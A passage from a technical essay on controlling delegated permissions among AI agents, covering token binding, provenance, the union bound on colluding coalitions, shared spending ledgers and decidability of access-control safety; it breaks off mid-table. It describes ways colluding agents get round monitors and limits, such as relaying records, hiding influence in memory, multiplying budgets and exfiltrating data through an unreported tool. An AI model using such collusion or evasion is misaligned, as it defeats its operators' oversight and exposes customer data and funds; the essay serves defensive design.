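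Connections also change while a system runs. Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues note in *Declarative Policies for Capability Control* that when a system assembles its code dynamically, it may be impossible to work out beforehand how capabilities will spread. Agents that write and run their own code raise the same difficulty.

### Binding the token to a key

The remaining defences try to make premise 3 false by giving the verifier more information. One binds each token to its holder's key, as Niyikiza's scheme does, so that a copy of the token is useless without that key. Engineers call such tokens sender-constrained.

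*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies how to tie an OAuth token to a client's key. The authorization server ties the token to the client's public key, and the client sends a new proof, signed with its private key, with each request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server receiving the request checks that the key matches the token and that the proof is recent. It can also require each proof to contain an unpredictable value it supplied, which prevents an attacker from stockpiling proofs for later.

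This defends well against theft, which is its stated aim. Fett and colleagues say that a proof shows possession of a key and is not an access control mechanism by itself. They also leave out of scope attacks in which malicious code running inside the legitimate client uses the client's key to sign whatever proofs it needs. They say the only feasible defence at this level is most likely to keep such code out. If Reader is willing to help, Sender gains the same advantage without any malicious code.

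The table shows what happens when Sender wants a customer record and Reader's token takes one of three forms.

| How Sender tries to get the record | Unbound token | Token bound to a key that Reader can copy | Token bound to a key locked in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals Reader's token | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Gets the token and a copy of any key from Reader | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
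| Gets the token, and Reader signs any proofs needed | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Asks Reader to look up the record and pass it on | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Locking the key in hardware is still worthwhile because Sender then needs Reader's help with every lookup and loses access when Reader stops helping or the token expires. But the hardware cannot detect whether Reader is signing for itself or for Sender. With standard DPoP proofs, Reader might not even know which record it is helping to fetch, because the proof leaves out the request body and the search terms in the request's address.

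### Recording purpose and origin

A token can also name a purpose, such as answering a particular billing complaint. If the verifier relies on Reader to state the purpose of each lookup, a colluding Reader will state the approved one. The company can instead have the verifier check that the complaint is open and concerns the customer whose record Reader requests. That check would stop Reader from fetching unrelated records for Sender because it narrows what Reader may read, but Reader could still pass on the record it was entitled to read.

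Provenance records give the verifier more information by tracing a request back to its origin. In Gallo's model, every request starts with a set of permissions, C₀, and the attenuation rule applies to each later step. An agent may use only the permissions that its current step carries, whatever else it holds. Checkpoints outside the agents' control observe each handover and sign a record of it. Suppose a request that starts with Sender carries only permission to send email. If Reader tries to look up a record in response, the verifier will refuse, even though Reader's own token would normally allow the lookup. With provenance records, the verifier can tell the two Tuesdays apart, so premise 3 is false.

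Gallo proves that no effect caused by a request can then exceed C₀, given two assumptions. One is complete mediation, which the attenuation proof also needed. The other is causal attribution, which means the system must assign every effect to the request that caused it. A willing Reader can defeat the second assumption. It remembers what Sender wants, lets the exchange end, and looks up the record during its next task for the orchestrator, which carries permission to read. The checkpoints would attribute that lookup to the orchestrator's request.

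Gallo acknowledges that the checkpoints record explicit handovers but miss influence that travels through memory, files, queues or databases. A company could close much of this gap by erasing Reader's memory between tasks and routing everything Reader receives through a checkpoint. But Reader could then carry over nothing it had learned from earlier tasks, and covert channels might remain.

Even perfect attribution might not stop the leak. If one of the orchestrator's requests carries permission both to read records and to email outsiders, Reader's lookup and Sender's email can both stem from that request without exceeding C₀.

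In a confused deputy attack, a program is tricked into misusing its authority. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that tracking the provenance of data can prevent every such attack, while capabilities can prevent only some. The guarantee does not cover accomplices, because they deliberately exclude programs that have declared themselves willing to act for another.

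### Bans that a system cannot enforce

Since Reader can always act for Sender, designers have to decide whether to forbid delegation they cannot prevent. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) records the argument against forbidding it. A keyholder who is not allowed to delegate can still lend out the key, or run a service that signs requests for the person who would have received the delegation. The ban is then ineffective, and it may encourage worse security practices.

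Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* applies the maxim to AI agents and shows how limiting delegation can backfire. Suppose you may query and update a database, but your permission has already been handed over the maximum number of times. You want a program you don't fully trust to run a query. The limit stops you from giving it a token for queries only, so you may be tempted to give it your own credential, which would also let it change the database in your name.

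The ban on delegation also weakens accountability. Suppose Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, who misuses the permission. Bucci and colleagues, in a report edited by Karp, explain that each delegator can hold the person they delegated to responsible, and can revoke that delegation without disturbing the others. If Bob instead shares his credential or makes requests for the others, the log shows only Bob. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, by Miller, Donnelley and Karp, distinguishes proactive controls, which help prevent harm, from reactive ones. A ban that people work around weakens reactive control and provides no proactive control.

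Karp would replace the ban with a polite request not to delegate. A holder with a good reason could override the request by giving a justification, and the log would record the exception. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar experimental system that warned users when a delegation broke company policy and let them explain themselves.

The SPKI working group considered the case against restricting delegation but still gave its certificates a flag that permits or forbids it. In Ellison's example, the US Commerce Department might authorise manufacturers to declare cryptographic software exportable but forbid them to pass the authorisation on, because it would want a direct legal agreement with each one. The group also assumed that users would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. A user could still run a service that signs for others, but perhaps not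 without a network connection. The group rejected numerical limits on the length of a delegation chain because nobody could predict the right number, and because such limits do not restrict how many agents each holder can delegate to.

Those assumptions are less likely to hold for AI agents, which usually have a network connection and, as Bucci and colleagues warn, may not keep their secrets. But the case for accountability is weaker too. Bucci and colleagues argue that tracking responsibility has almost no benefit because nobody can punish an agent, particularly one that exists for only a few seconds. Blaming the person who wrote the prompt may be unfair if the prompt was innocuous. Their argument goes a little too far, because a record of who delegated to whom also lets the company revoke the right token and find the other agents involved.

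Karp's argument is mainly about people who want to follow the rules but also have a job to do. Many agents will fit that description, and for them an open way to delegate is safer than a ban they will work around. Colluding agents have no reason to use it, since it would record what they are doing. Offering it might still make them easier to catch, because honest agents would have less need to share credentials, so any sharing would look more suspicious.

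A strict ban makes sense where the company can enforce it, for instance on an agent whose key is locked in hardware and that connects only to one database. Reader also has to report what it finds.

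## The most that colluders can do when attenuation holds

A verifier can't stop Reader from looking up records on Sender's behalf, but it can refuse any request that neither of them has permission to make. This limit on a group is called the union bound. Let C be a coalition, and let G be the set of tokens that parties outside C have issued to members of C. If the attenuation rule holds at every handover, every request that the verifier accepts from a member of C lies in

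⋃ S(g), taken over all tokens g in G.

Colluders can make a request only if someone outside the group allowed at least one of them to make it. Tokens that members issue to one another don't let the group make any additional requests.

### Why the bound holds

Like the attenuation proof, this proof assumes unforgeability and complete mediation. It also assumes that parties outside the coalition keep their signing keys secret, and that the verifier judges each request under a single chain of tokens. Suppose the verifier accepts a request r from a member of C.

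1. The verifier accepted r under some chain t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, so r is in S(tₙ). The caller signed with the key named in tₙ, so the holder of tₙ belongs to C.
2. Walk back along the chain from tₙ and stop at the first token whose issuer is outside C. Call it g. The walk always reaches such a token, because an honest authorization server issued t₀.
3. The holder of g belongs to C. If g is tₙ, step 1 has shown this already. Otherwise the holder of g issued the next token in the chain, and the walk went past that token because its issuer was in C. So g is in G.
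4. Attenuation holds at every link from g to tₙ, so S(tₙ) ⊆ S(g), and r is in S(g).

In the three-hop chain from the opening section, the orchestrator may pay invoices of up to $5,000, Payer up to $1,000, and Helper up to $200 to Northgate Paper only. If Payer and Helper collude, they can't pay an invoice above $1,000, because the only grant they hold from outside the pair is the one the orchestrator gave Payer. If Reader and Sender join them, the group can also look up records and send emails, but it still can't pay a $3,000 invoice. If the orchestrator joins too, the group can pay that invoice, because it can now use the server's $5,000 grant to the orchestrator. Narrow grants therefore protect the company only while the agent that issued them stays honest.

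The bound covers only requests that members of C sign, so C must include any agent that the colluders could trick into signing for them.

The single-chain condition is easy to overlook. Suppose Payer has one token for payments of up to $1,000 to Northgate Paper and another for payments of up to $200 to any supplier. A verifier that took the amount from the first token and the supplier from the second would let Payer send $1,000 to any supplier, which neither token allows. Zhang and Zhang (2026) therefore explicitly assume that the monitor never combines two grants to justify one action in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, a paper on agents that change after deployment.

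### A proof for shared data

*GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk et al., 2026) proves the bound for data that several devices share without a central server. Each device keeps its own copy, called a replica, and decides for itself which changes to accept. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice owns a travel plan. She gives her colleague Bob access to the inspection entries, and Bob gives Eve, who works for the customer, access to the entry for a single valve.

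Every grant points to the earlier grant that authorizes it. A replica treats a grant as valid only if the earlier grant is valid, the issuer of the new grant received the earlier one, and the new permissions lie within the old ones. The chain must end at the system's first grant, which gives Alice every permission.

The adversary may control any group of replicas, which can drop messages, invent them, or send conflicting changes to different peers. It can't forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. By the theorem, if a member of the group issues a valid grant, that grant's chain must include one at least as broad that a member received from outside the group. The proof follows the chain backward, as before. If the group includes Alice, the theorem is still true but useless, since she held every permission from the start.

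Another theorem in the paper is that an honest replica includes a change only if a valid, unrevoked grant covers it. Revocation is complicated because the devices share no clock. Suppose someone steals Eve's tablet and Alice revokes Eve's access. The thief can make a new change and leave the revocation out of its list of earlier events, so that the change seems to have happened at the same time as the revocation. Honest replicas therefore reject every change made with Eve's access that Alice had not seen when she revoked it, including any legitimate changes Eve made just before the theft.

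For reading, Kuessner and colleagues made the opposite choice, because nobody can recall data from a device that already has it. A revoked device may still receive changes made before the revocation or at the same time. Colluders can exploit this rule by having a member that still has write access republish old data in a backdated change, which the member that lost access may then read. Their guarantee excludes this leak, as well as the simpler one in which a colluder sends an accomplice whatever it can read.

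### A proof for payment tokens

*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) starts with a user who wants an assistant to pay one invoice of at most $50 to one merchant this week. The paper's token allows only that payment. The assistant can narrow the token further, for instance to $20 for a subcontractor.

They state the guarantee as a game against an adversary that acts as the whole coalition. The adversary can have honest holders create tokens, narrow them and make payments while it watches. It can also demand any of these tokens and their keys. It wins if a merchant accepts a payment outside all the authority that honest holders handed over, unless an honest holder made that same payment. Without this exception, the adversary could win by altering the random part of the signature on a payment it had watched, which would create a different record of the same payment without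 giving the adversary any more power.

The proof assumes that the adversary has won and looks at the key that signed the winning payment.

- If an honest holder kept that key, the holder never signed this payment. Either someone forged the signature or two different payments have the same hash.
- If an honest holder handed that key over, a genuine chain would limit it to a purpose that the coalition was entitled to. The payment lies outside all of those purposes, so the chain isn't genuine.
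- If the coalition made the key itself, no honest party certified it, so again the chain isn't genuine.

A chain that isn't genuine has a first certificate that no honest party issued. The key that appears to have signed it belonged to an honest holder. If that holder had given the key to the coalition, everything further down the chain would fall within what the coalition was given, but the payment does not. So the holder must have kept the key, and the certificate is a forgery.

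This gives a limit on the adversary's chance of winning:

Pr[win] ≤ q · (chance of forging a holder's signature) + (chance of forging the bank's signature) + (chance of finding a hash collision)

Here q is the number of honest holders' keys. If the cryptography is sound, the total is negligible, so the result is as reliable as the signatures and the hash function. Each token is a digital coin that the bank has signed. The result applies to each coin separately and then to the union over all coins, because a payment presents only one coin.

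Mittal and Thakkar also distinguish what a token permits from what its issuer meant. Suppose a company issues a key for signing releases of one software project, but the rule only checks that the file's name starts with the project's name. A malicious file with the right name then passes without any forgery. The scheme has failed under Mittal and Thakkar's definition, but this doesn't violate the usual definition of unforgeability. The union bound has the same weakness as the usual definition, since S(g) contains everything the token allows, including actions the issuer allowed by mistake.

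Some kinds of secret can't have a comparable bound. In functional encryption, each key reveals one function of the encrypted data, such as an average, and nothing else. Mittal and Thakkar cite a proof that no scheme handling arbitrary functions can meet a strong, simulation-based definition of security when an unlimited number of key holders collude. The proof concerns what colluders can learn from ciphertexts, so it doesn't affect the bound on accepted requests.

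### From requests to effects

The company cares about what happens after the verifier accepts a request. Zhang and Zhang prove a bound on effects, for agents that acquire new tools, memories and sub-agents while a user's grant is still in force. The user sets a ceiling, B. A good record can earn the agent more active authority, P, but never above the ceiling. For an action a taken in state S, their argument is a row of inclusions:

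Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Eff(S, a) is the set of effects the action actually has, and Req(a) is the set the monitor identifies as requested. The non-amplification theorem extends this to delegated grants. However often the agent changes, all its protected effects lie within the union of the user's grants. The proof traces each grant back to the user, much like the walk above, and assumes that the agent cannot alter the monitor.

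The first inclusion is the hardest to meet in practice. In one of Zhang and Zhang's constructions, an agent has permission to run tests on its own machine. The software around the model then loads a network tool without reporting it to the monitor. The agent runs the tests and sends their output to an outside server, and the monitor allows this because it sees only a local test. The agent can repeat this any number of times. Limiting requests therefore limits effects only if the monitor's description of each tool is complete.

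Even a complete picture covers only one effect at a time. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent may read a secret under one grant and send a message under another. Each effect is within its own grant, but the two together may disclose the secret. They say that keeping data confidential would require labels that track where information goes, in addition to their bound.

Let L be the set of lookups that Reader may make and M the set of emails that Sender may send, and let L* be the set of all finite sequences of requests from L. If the two agents work separately, their possible sequences are L* ∪ M*, which contain only lookups or only emails. By working together, they can produce every sequence in (L ∪ M)*, including the leak, which is a lookup followed by an email that contains the result. The union bound permits this leak because it only requires each request to belong to L ∪ M, and both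 the lookup and the email do.

Permitted steps can combine effects as well as information. Zhang and Zhang describe a permitted change to a program's dependencies followed by a permitted edit to its configuration, which together open a network connection that the grant did not allow. They call this compositional drift and regard it as the main open problem in their model. Enforcing rules against particular combinations, such as separation of duty, requires a record of what the group has already done.

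### Five children and one budget

Colluding agents can exceed a limit even when all their requests are of the same kind, by repeating them. Suppose a parent agent has a total budget of $1,000 and derives tokens for five children, each with a budget of $1,000. No child's limit exceeds its parent's, so all five handovers are valid attenuations. If the verifier counts spending separately for each token, the children can spend $5,000 between them, and the parent can spend another $1,000 with its own token.

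The union bound holds throughout, because the parent could have made each payment, and a set of allowed requests doesn't limit how many times each request is made. The structured version of Zhang and Zhang's model appears to have the same gap. Each grant has a budget of actions, a child's budget may not exceed its parent's, and the monitor counts actions under each grant. These definitions don't limit the total of the children's budgets, so a parent with ten actions could give five children ten each. Their theorem would still hold, because it concerns the kinds of effect and the resources that a grant covers.

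A dishonest parent can do this without accomplices by generating five keys, deriving a token for each, and spending the budget five times.

### Why offline checks can't keep the total

A verifier that keeps no records decides from the token and the request alone, so it gives the same answer every time someone presents the same pair. Mittal and Thakkar conclude that such a verifier can enforce which operations a token allows but not how many times its holder uses it. Narrowing the token doesn't limit reuse, because the holder can present a narrower token again just as easily.

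Giving each verifier its own memory solves only part of the problem. Suppose one child pays Northgate Paper $1,000 while another pays a different supplier $1,000, and each supplier runs its own verifier. Each verifier has the same information it would have if the other payment had never happened. Since each would have to accept its payment in that case, both accept. To hold the total at $1,000, the verifiers must share information before they accept, or someone must divide the budget among them in advance.

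| How the company handles a $1,000 budget for five children | Most the children can spend |
|---|---|
| Full budget in each token, no records | No limit |
| Full budget in each token, spending counted per token | $5,000 |
| $200 in each token, spending counted per token | $1,000 |
| One ledger for all five tokens | $1,000 |

Splitting the budget is simple, but it can leave one child short while others have money to spare. Suppose five children get $200 each, and their bills come to $350, $50, $100, $100 and $200. The bills total $800, less than the $1,000 handed out, yet the first child is $150 short while the others have $350 left. To guarantee that any one child could pay a $350 bill, the parent would have to give all five $350, or $1,750 in total. It could reclaim unspent money instead, but then it would need a reliable record of what each child had spent.

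Spending against each $200 share still has to be tracked, because a child could present its token to several suppliers. If each share names a single supplier, that supplier can track the spending without contacting anyone, but the child can't buy from any other supplier. Splitting the budget also relies on the parent being honest. A supplier that sees one child's chain can check that $200 is no more than $1,000, but it can't see the other four chains to check that the shares total no more than $1,000.

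### Tracing a second payment

Mittal and Thakkar accept that an offline merchant can't recognise a coin that its holder has already spent elsewhere. Their token makes the second payment traceable instead, with a method from earlier work on electronic cash. Each coin contains four secret numbers: u, which leads to the account that withdrew it, and s, a₁ and a₂. To pay, the holder takes a challenge number d, calculated from the details of the payment, and reveals

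r₁ = usd + a₁ and r₂ = sd + a₂

(all arithmetic is modulo a large prime). After one payment, a₁ and a₂ still mask u. A second payment has a different challenge, d′, and gives two new values, r₁′ and r₂′. Subtraction removes the masks:

(r₁ − r₁′) / (r₂ − r₂′) = us(d − d′) / s(d − d′) = u

Once the merchants have deposited both payments, the bank can calculate u and find the account.

This works less well for a company with five agents. Whoever passes a coin on has to include its secret numbers, and the trace leads to the account that withdrew the coin, however many agents have held it since. If all five agents spend the same $50 coin at different merchants, they spend $250 in total, and the calculation identifies the company but not which agent overspent. Mittal and Thakkar's proof against false accusation doesn't help either, because it covers only account holders who neither shared the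 coin nor spent it twice.

### Reserving before paying

To prevent the overspending, every payment has to update a common record before it goes out. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, built and tested a system that works this way. A user approves a set of actions together with a quota, and a central store keeps the count for that approval. The store behaves as though it handled requests one at a time in a single order. For each action, the system goes through these steps:

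1. It matches the request against what the user approved.
2. In one indivisible operation, it reserves a unit of the quota and issues a credential for one use.
3. The component that holds the real password or payment key claims the credential, and the store marks the unit as in flight.
4. That component checks the exact request again, along with the current state of the outside service, and sends it.
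5. When the service confirms the result, the store records the unit as spent.

Each child has to reserve a unit before paying, because if two children only read the balance first, both could see one unit left and both could pay. With a reservation, one of them gets the unit and the store refuses the other.

A lost reply causes a subtler problem. Suppose the service makes a payment but its confirmation never arrives. If the system assumed that the payment had failed and returned the unit, an agent could use that unit to pay again. AID-Guard keeps the unit charged while the outcome is unclear, and it doesn't take an agent's word for what happened. Before it frees the unit or lets anyone try again, it requires evidence from the service side that no payment took place, together with a block that stops the original request from going through late. With both in place, it either releases the unit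 or allows one replacement request, which inherits the same reservation. Write E(r) for the set of effects charged to reservation r. Then

|E(r)| ≤ 1

even if a replacement takes over. An approval with a quota of Q units can therefore produce at most Q effects.

Tong and colleagues don't discuss sibling agents with overlapping budgets. But the quota is attached to the user's approval, so five children working under one approval would share one count. The quota counts uses rather than dollars. The company could cap the total at $1,000 by approving ten payments of up to $100 each, but a $30 bill would use up one of the ten. A ledger that reserved dollar amounts would avoid that waste.

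In tests with the payment service Stripe, all 210 trials of the normal path ended as planned. In 30 further trials, Tong and colleagues released a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment at the same moment. The cancellation won every time, so these trials didn't test what happens when the confirmation wins, though others covered completed payments with lost replies. The guarantee also depends on the outside service. If it can't look up a past request or permanently block a cancelled one, a payment whose outcome is unclear stays charged and the agent isn't allowed to try again.

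With the prototype, a typical action took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without the protection. Most of the delay came from repeated checks and from saving each step to disk. Keeping the count added little, and in a separate benchmark the database handled 1,373 transactions a second with eight writers. Narrow approvals also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 when each approval covered one exact call, compared with 41 without protection. In a later run, looser approvals that allowed three uses raised its score from 12 to 22, although Tong and colleagues caution that they can't reliably estimate the size of the effect.

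All of this again depends on complete mediation, since Tong and colleagues assume that every route to a protected effect passes through their system. The prototype checks a list of known routes but doesn't search for others. A shared ledger also allows one hostile child to spend the entire $1,000 before the rest have started, which separate shares would prevent. The company can combine the two by using a ledger to limit total spending to $1,000 and capping each child at $350. The first child can then pay its $350 bill, and no single child can leave the others with less than $650.

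## Whether dangerous coalitions can be found in advance

The union bound limits what a given coalition can do. Before deploying its agents, the company also wants to know whether any dangerous coalition exists. This is harder to check because agents can hand permissions to one another. Sender can't read customer records today, but a series of permitted handovers might give it access. Depending on the rules for handovers, checking for such a series can be quick, too slow to be practical, or impossible for any algorithm to do in general.

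### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe a system by its access matrix. This table has a row for every subject (a user or program) and a column for every object (a file, for instance, or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. Part of the company's matrix might look like this:

| | Customer records | Outside email | Payments |
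|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | own, read | own, send | own, pay |
| Reader | read | | |
| Sender | | send | |
| Payer | | | pay |

Commands change the matrix. A command first tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed list of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might be "if x owns the file, enter *read* into y's cell for that file".

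A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it. Almost any useful system is unsafe by this definition, since the orchestrator can give Sender the right to read. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first removing the subjects the analyst trusts not to pass the right on. The remaining subjects may run any commands in any order, so the test treats them as a coalition. If the orchestrator is trustworthy and only owners can confer rights, the other three agents can't get Sender the right to read. Reader could still pass Sender the text of a record, but the matrix doesn't track copies of data.

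### Why no algorithm can always answer it

Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof makes a permission system simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that scans one cell at a time. It follows a fixed table that gives, for each state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

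The permission system represents the machine as follows:

- Each tape cell is a subject, and each subject owns the next one along.
- A subject holds the symbol in its cell as a right to itself.
- The subject under the head also holds the machine's current state as a right to itself.
- The last subject holds a right called *end*.

Suppose the machine is in state q and the head is on cell 2, which contains X. The table's rule for this case is to write Y, enter state p and move left. The matching command checks that subject 1 owns subject 2 and that subject 2 holds q and X. It then deletes q and X from subject 2, enters Y there, and enters p into subject 1. If the head moves past the last subject, another command creates a new subject and links it to the end of the chain.

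Only one command can apply at any moment, so the permission system must follow the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every permission system could therefore decide which machines reach their final state, which no algorithm can do.

Choosing a different algorithm for each system wouldn't help either. Some Turing machines can simulate all others, and encoding one of these gives a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix.

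Harrison and colleagues caution against drawing too broad a conclusion from this. They compare it with a known result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but the designer of a particular language can often prove that its grammar is not. They write that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who have to work on restricted or individual cases.

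### Restricted cases and two corrections

If no command can create subjects or objects, the tape can't grow. The matrix then has only finitely many possible contents, so an algorithm can decide safety by searching them all. The same holds for any real computer, because its memory is limited. But Harrison and colleagues show that the problem without creation is complete for polynomial space, so solving it probably takes exponential time, which would make safety impractical to check.

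Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one step. Such a command can't both create a subject and link it to the chain, so the encoding no longer works. For any fixed set of one-step commands, the check takes polynomial time. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a leak is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Harrison and colleagues admit that one-step systems aren't realistic, since even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two steps.

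In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the proof for one-step systems. The proof, which several textbooks had reprinted, assumed that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak. Their counterexample has one subject, which starts with right r to itself, and two commands, one that removes r and one that enters it. Entering r first changes nothing, because the subject already has it. Removing r and then entering it puts r into a cell that lacked it just before, which counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. Tripunitara and Li repair the proof and show that the result still holds.

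Tripunitara and Li also question the 1976 definition of a leak, under which a leak would occur if Reader's token expired and the orchestrator renewed it. They prefer "simple safety", the question of whether a subject can gain a right that it did not have at the start. This is closer to what the company wants to know, but they prove that it is undecidable too. The Turing machine encoding still works because the final-state right is absent at the start.

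The other error was that Harrison and colleagues worked in the wrong direction. To prove that the question "can this right leak for this particular object?" is undecidable, they needed to translate a problem already known to be undecidable into that question. Instead, they tried to translate the question into their general one. Tripunitara and Li list five flaws in this translation, which would not have proved undecidability even if it were correct, and supply one in the right direction.

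### Take-grant and the number of conspirators

The take-grant model allows only four kinds of change, and its version of the safety question is easy. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, represents a system as a graph in which arrows run from subjects to the things they have rights to. Two of the rights, *take* and *grant*, control how the others spread:

- Take: if x has the take right to y, x can copy any of y's rights to itself.
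- Grant: if x has the grant right to y, x can copy any of its own rights to y.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and have any rights to it.
- Remove: x can give up any of its rights.

Subjects can create new subjects without limit, as in the undecidable case. Even so, an algorithm can test whether a subject could ever gain a given right in time proportional to the size of the graph. When every node is a subject, the test has two parts. Somebody must already hold the right, and a chain of take and grant arrows must connect that holder to the subject that wants it. The arrows can point either way. (Direction does matter where the chain passes through passive objects, such as files.)

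If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass in either direction between them, even when only one can take rights from the other. Suppose Reader can take rights from Sender, but Sender has no rights to Reader. Sender creates a mailbox and keeps the take and grant rights to it. Reader takes the grant right to the mailbox from Sender and uses it to put a copy of its own right to read the records inside. Sender then takes that right from the mailbox and can read the records.

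Snyder also worked out how many subjects must act for a transfer to succeed. Suppose only Reader can read the records, and a third agent, Relay, connects Reader to Sender.

| How the agents are connected | Who must act for Sender to gain the read right |
|---|---|
| Sender can take from Relay, and Relay can take from Reader | Sender alone |
| Reader can grant to Relay, and Relay can grant to Sender | Reader and Relay |
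| Sender and Reader can each take from Relay | All three |

In the first arrangement, Sender takes from Relay the right to take from Reader, then takes the read right from Reader. Snyder calls this theft because no original holder of the read right grants it. In the last arrangement, Sender and Reader can both take from Relay but can't give it anything, so Relay has to create a mailbox for them.

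For larger systems, Snyder first finds everything that each subject can reach by its own actions. He then draws a second graph, linking two subjects if their reaches overlap in a way that lets a right pass between them. The smallest number of conspirators is the number of subjects on the shortest path in this graph from those that can obtain the right from a holder to those that can deliver it to its destination. Building the graph for n subjects takes about n² operations, so the company doesn't have to check every possible group. It can also use the minimum number of conspirators to compare designs. If a transfer needs three agents, an attacker who has compromised one of them still needs two more.

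The count covers transfers of rights, but Reader transfers only information when it relays a record. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, extends the analysis to this case and gives the number of actors necessary and sufficient to share information. He also uses this analysis to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft. Snyder had left a similar problem open, noting that conspirators might remove rights afterwards to hide their actions.

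### Protocols that only narrow

Whether safety is decidable depends partly on how subjects create other subjects. The reading list *The safety problem in access control* includes two relevant papers by Ravi Sandhu. The 1988 paper analyses "acyclic attenuating schemes", for which an algorithm can decide safety, and the 1992 paper proves that safety is undecidable with "cyclic creates". In Sandhu's model, each subject has a type, and a scheme states which types can create which. A scheme is acyclic if no type can lead back to itself through other types. A type can still create more subjects of its own type, provided that the child starts with no more rights than its parent had. These limits rule out the Turing machine encoding, which needs an endless line of new subjects, each able to do as much as the one before.

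Token protocols that only narrow fixed grants are simpler still. Suppose the parties outside a coalition will issue no more tokens. The company can then find out whether the coalition can ever make a certain request by checking whether any token the coalition's members received from outside allows that request. If they received 50 such tokens, this takes at most 50 checks, of the kind a verifier makes on every call. By the union bound, the tokens members issue to one another cannot change the answer, even if they create a million sub-agents.

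The undecidability proof by Harrison and colleagues doesn't apply here because its commands can give a subject a right that nobody held before, which attenuation forbids. In the encoding, a subject gains right p because rights q and X were present. With attenuation, every right comes from one at least as broad, so a right that is absent at the start can never appear. The proof therefore doesn't show that it is impossible to work out what colluding holders of attenuating tokens may request.

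The 1976 undecidability result can become relevant again if the tokens don't stay fixed. A company's policy engine might issue new tokens based on the permissions agents already hold, for example by giving an agent a third permission once it has two others. The engine's rules are then commands in that paper's sense. If they are general enough and agents can create other agents without limit, safety may be undecidable even though every token, once issued, obeys the attenuation rule.

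Real policy systems usually have limits that keep the question decidable, but it can still be hard. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines Next Generation Access Control, an American standard that grants access through attributes such as a person's role. A user can reach a resource if a path of attributes connects them, and commands add or remove links. Tan and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible users, resources and attributes, and that each command performs one step. Under these assumptions, they prove that checking safety is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that there is none.

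The difficulty comes from links that exclude each other. A company may decide that nobody can both prepare and authorise paychecks. Such a rule makes abuse by one person harder, but it can also make the system harder to analyse, because an attacker's path can never use two conflicting links. Tan and colleagues show that finding such a path is at least as hard as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every combination, but realistic groups of mutually exclusive attributes push it close to its worst case.

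### Appeals to Rice's theorem

Another argument for undecidability is about the agents' programs instead of their permissions. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Passes customer records to Sender" looks like such a property, so the theorem appears to make collusion undecidable.

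Whether that follows depends on the reduction behind it. One simple reduction takes any program M and builds an agent that first runs M and then, if M finishes, sends Sender a customer record. This agent leaks if and only if M finishes. We could therefore use a perfect leak detector to determine, for every program, whether it finishes, which no algorithm can do.

The reduction is valid, but it assumes that an agent can be any program, with unlimited time and memory. A language model that reads and writes a limited amount of text for each task, and stores nothing else, performs a bounded computation. In principle, an analyst could check all its possible inputs and outputs, although there are far too many to check in practice. Rice's theorem fits better if the agents can write code and run it without limits on time or memory. An argument that cites the theorem should state which kind of agent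 it covers. Harrison and colleagues wrote out every command in their encoding, so a reader can check which features of a permission system their proof needs.

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it only rules out a method that gives the right answer about every program. The company can still assume that every agent relays whatever it can, which flags many honest agents but misses no leak along the paths it covers. The theorem also does not affect the union bound. The verifier can tell from Payer's token whether it allows a payment of $3,000, without knowing anything about Payer's program.

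### Groups that hold every permission for a task

Separation of duty poses a hard problem even when the permissions are fixed and nobody tries to predict the agents' behaviour. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri consider a policy that requires at least k users to complete a task, which means that no group of k − 1 users may together hold all the permissions for it.

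Their example is a purchase with four steps: placing the order, recording the invoice, confirming that the goods arrived and authorising payment. The policy requires at least three people to complete them. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob's roles in accounting and quality let him record invoices and place orders. Together, the two of them can complete all four steps, which breaks the policy.

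Finding dangerous coalitions is a form of the set cover problem. Given a collection of items and some of its subsets, the problem is to decide whether B of those subsets together contain every item. Here the items are the permissions a task needs, each agent's permissions form a subset, and B is k − 1, where k is the smallest number of agents the task is meant to require. For example, if a payment task needs six permissions and the company wants it to take at least three agents, then k = 3 and B = 2, and a dangerous coalition is any two agents who together hold all six permissions.

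| Agent | Add supplier | Place order | Record invoice | Confirm delivery | Approve payment | Send payment |
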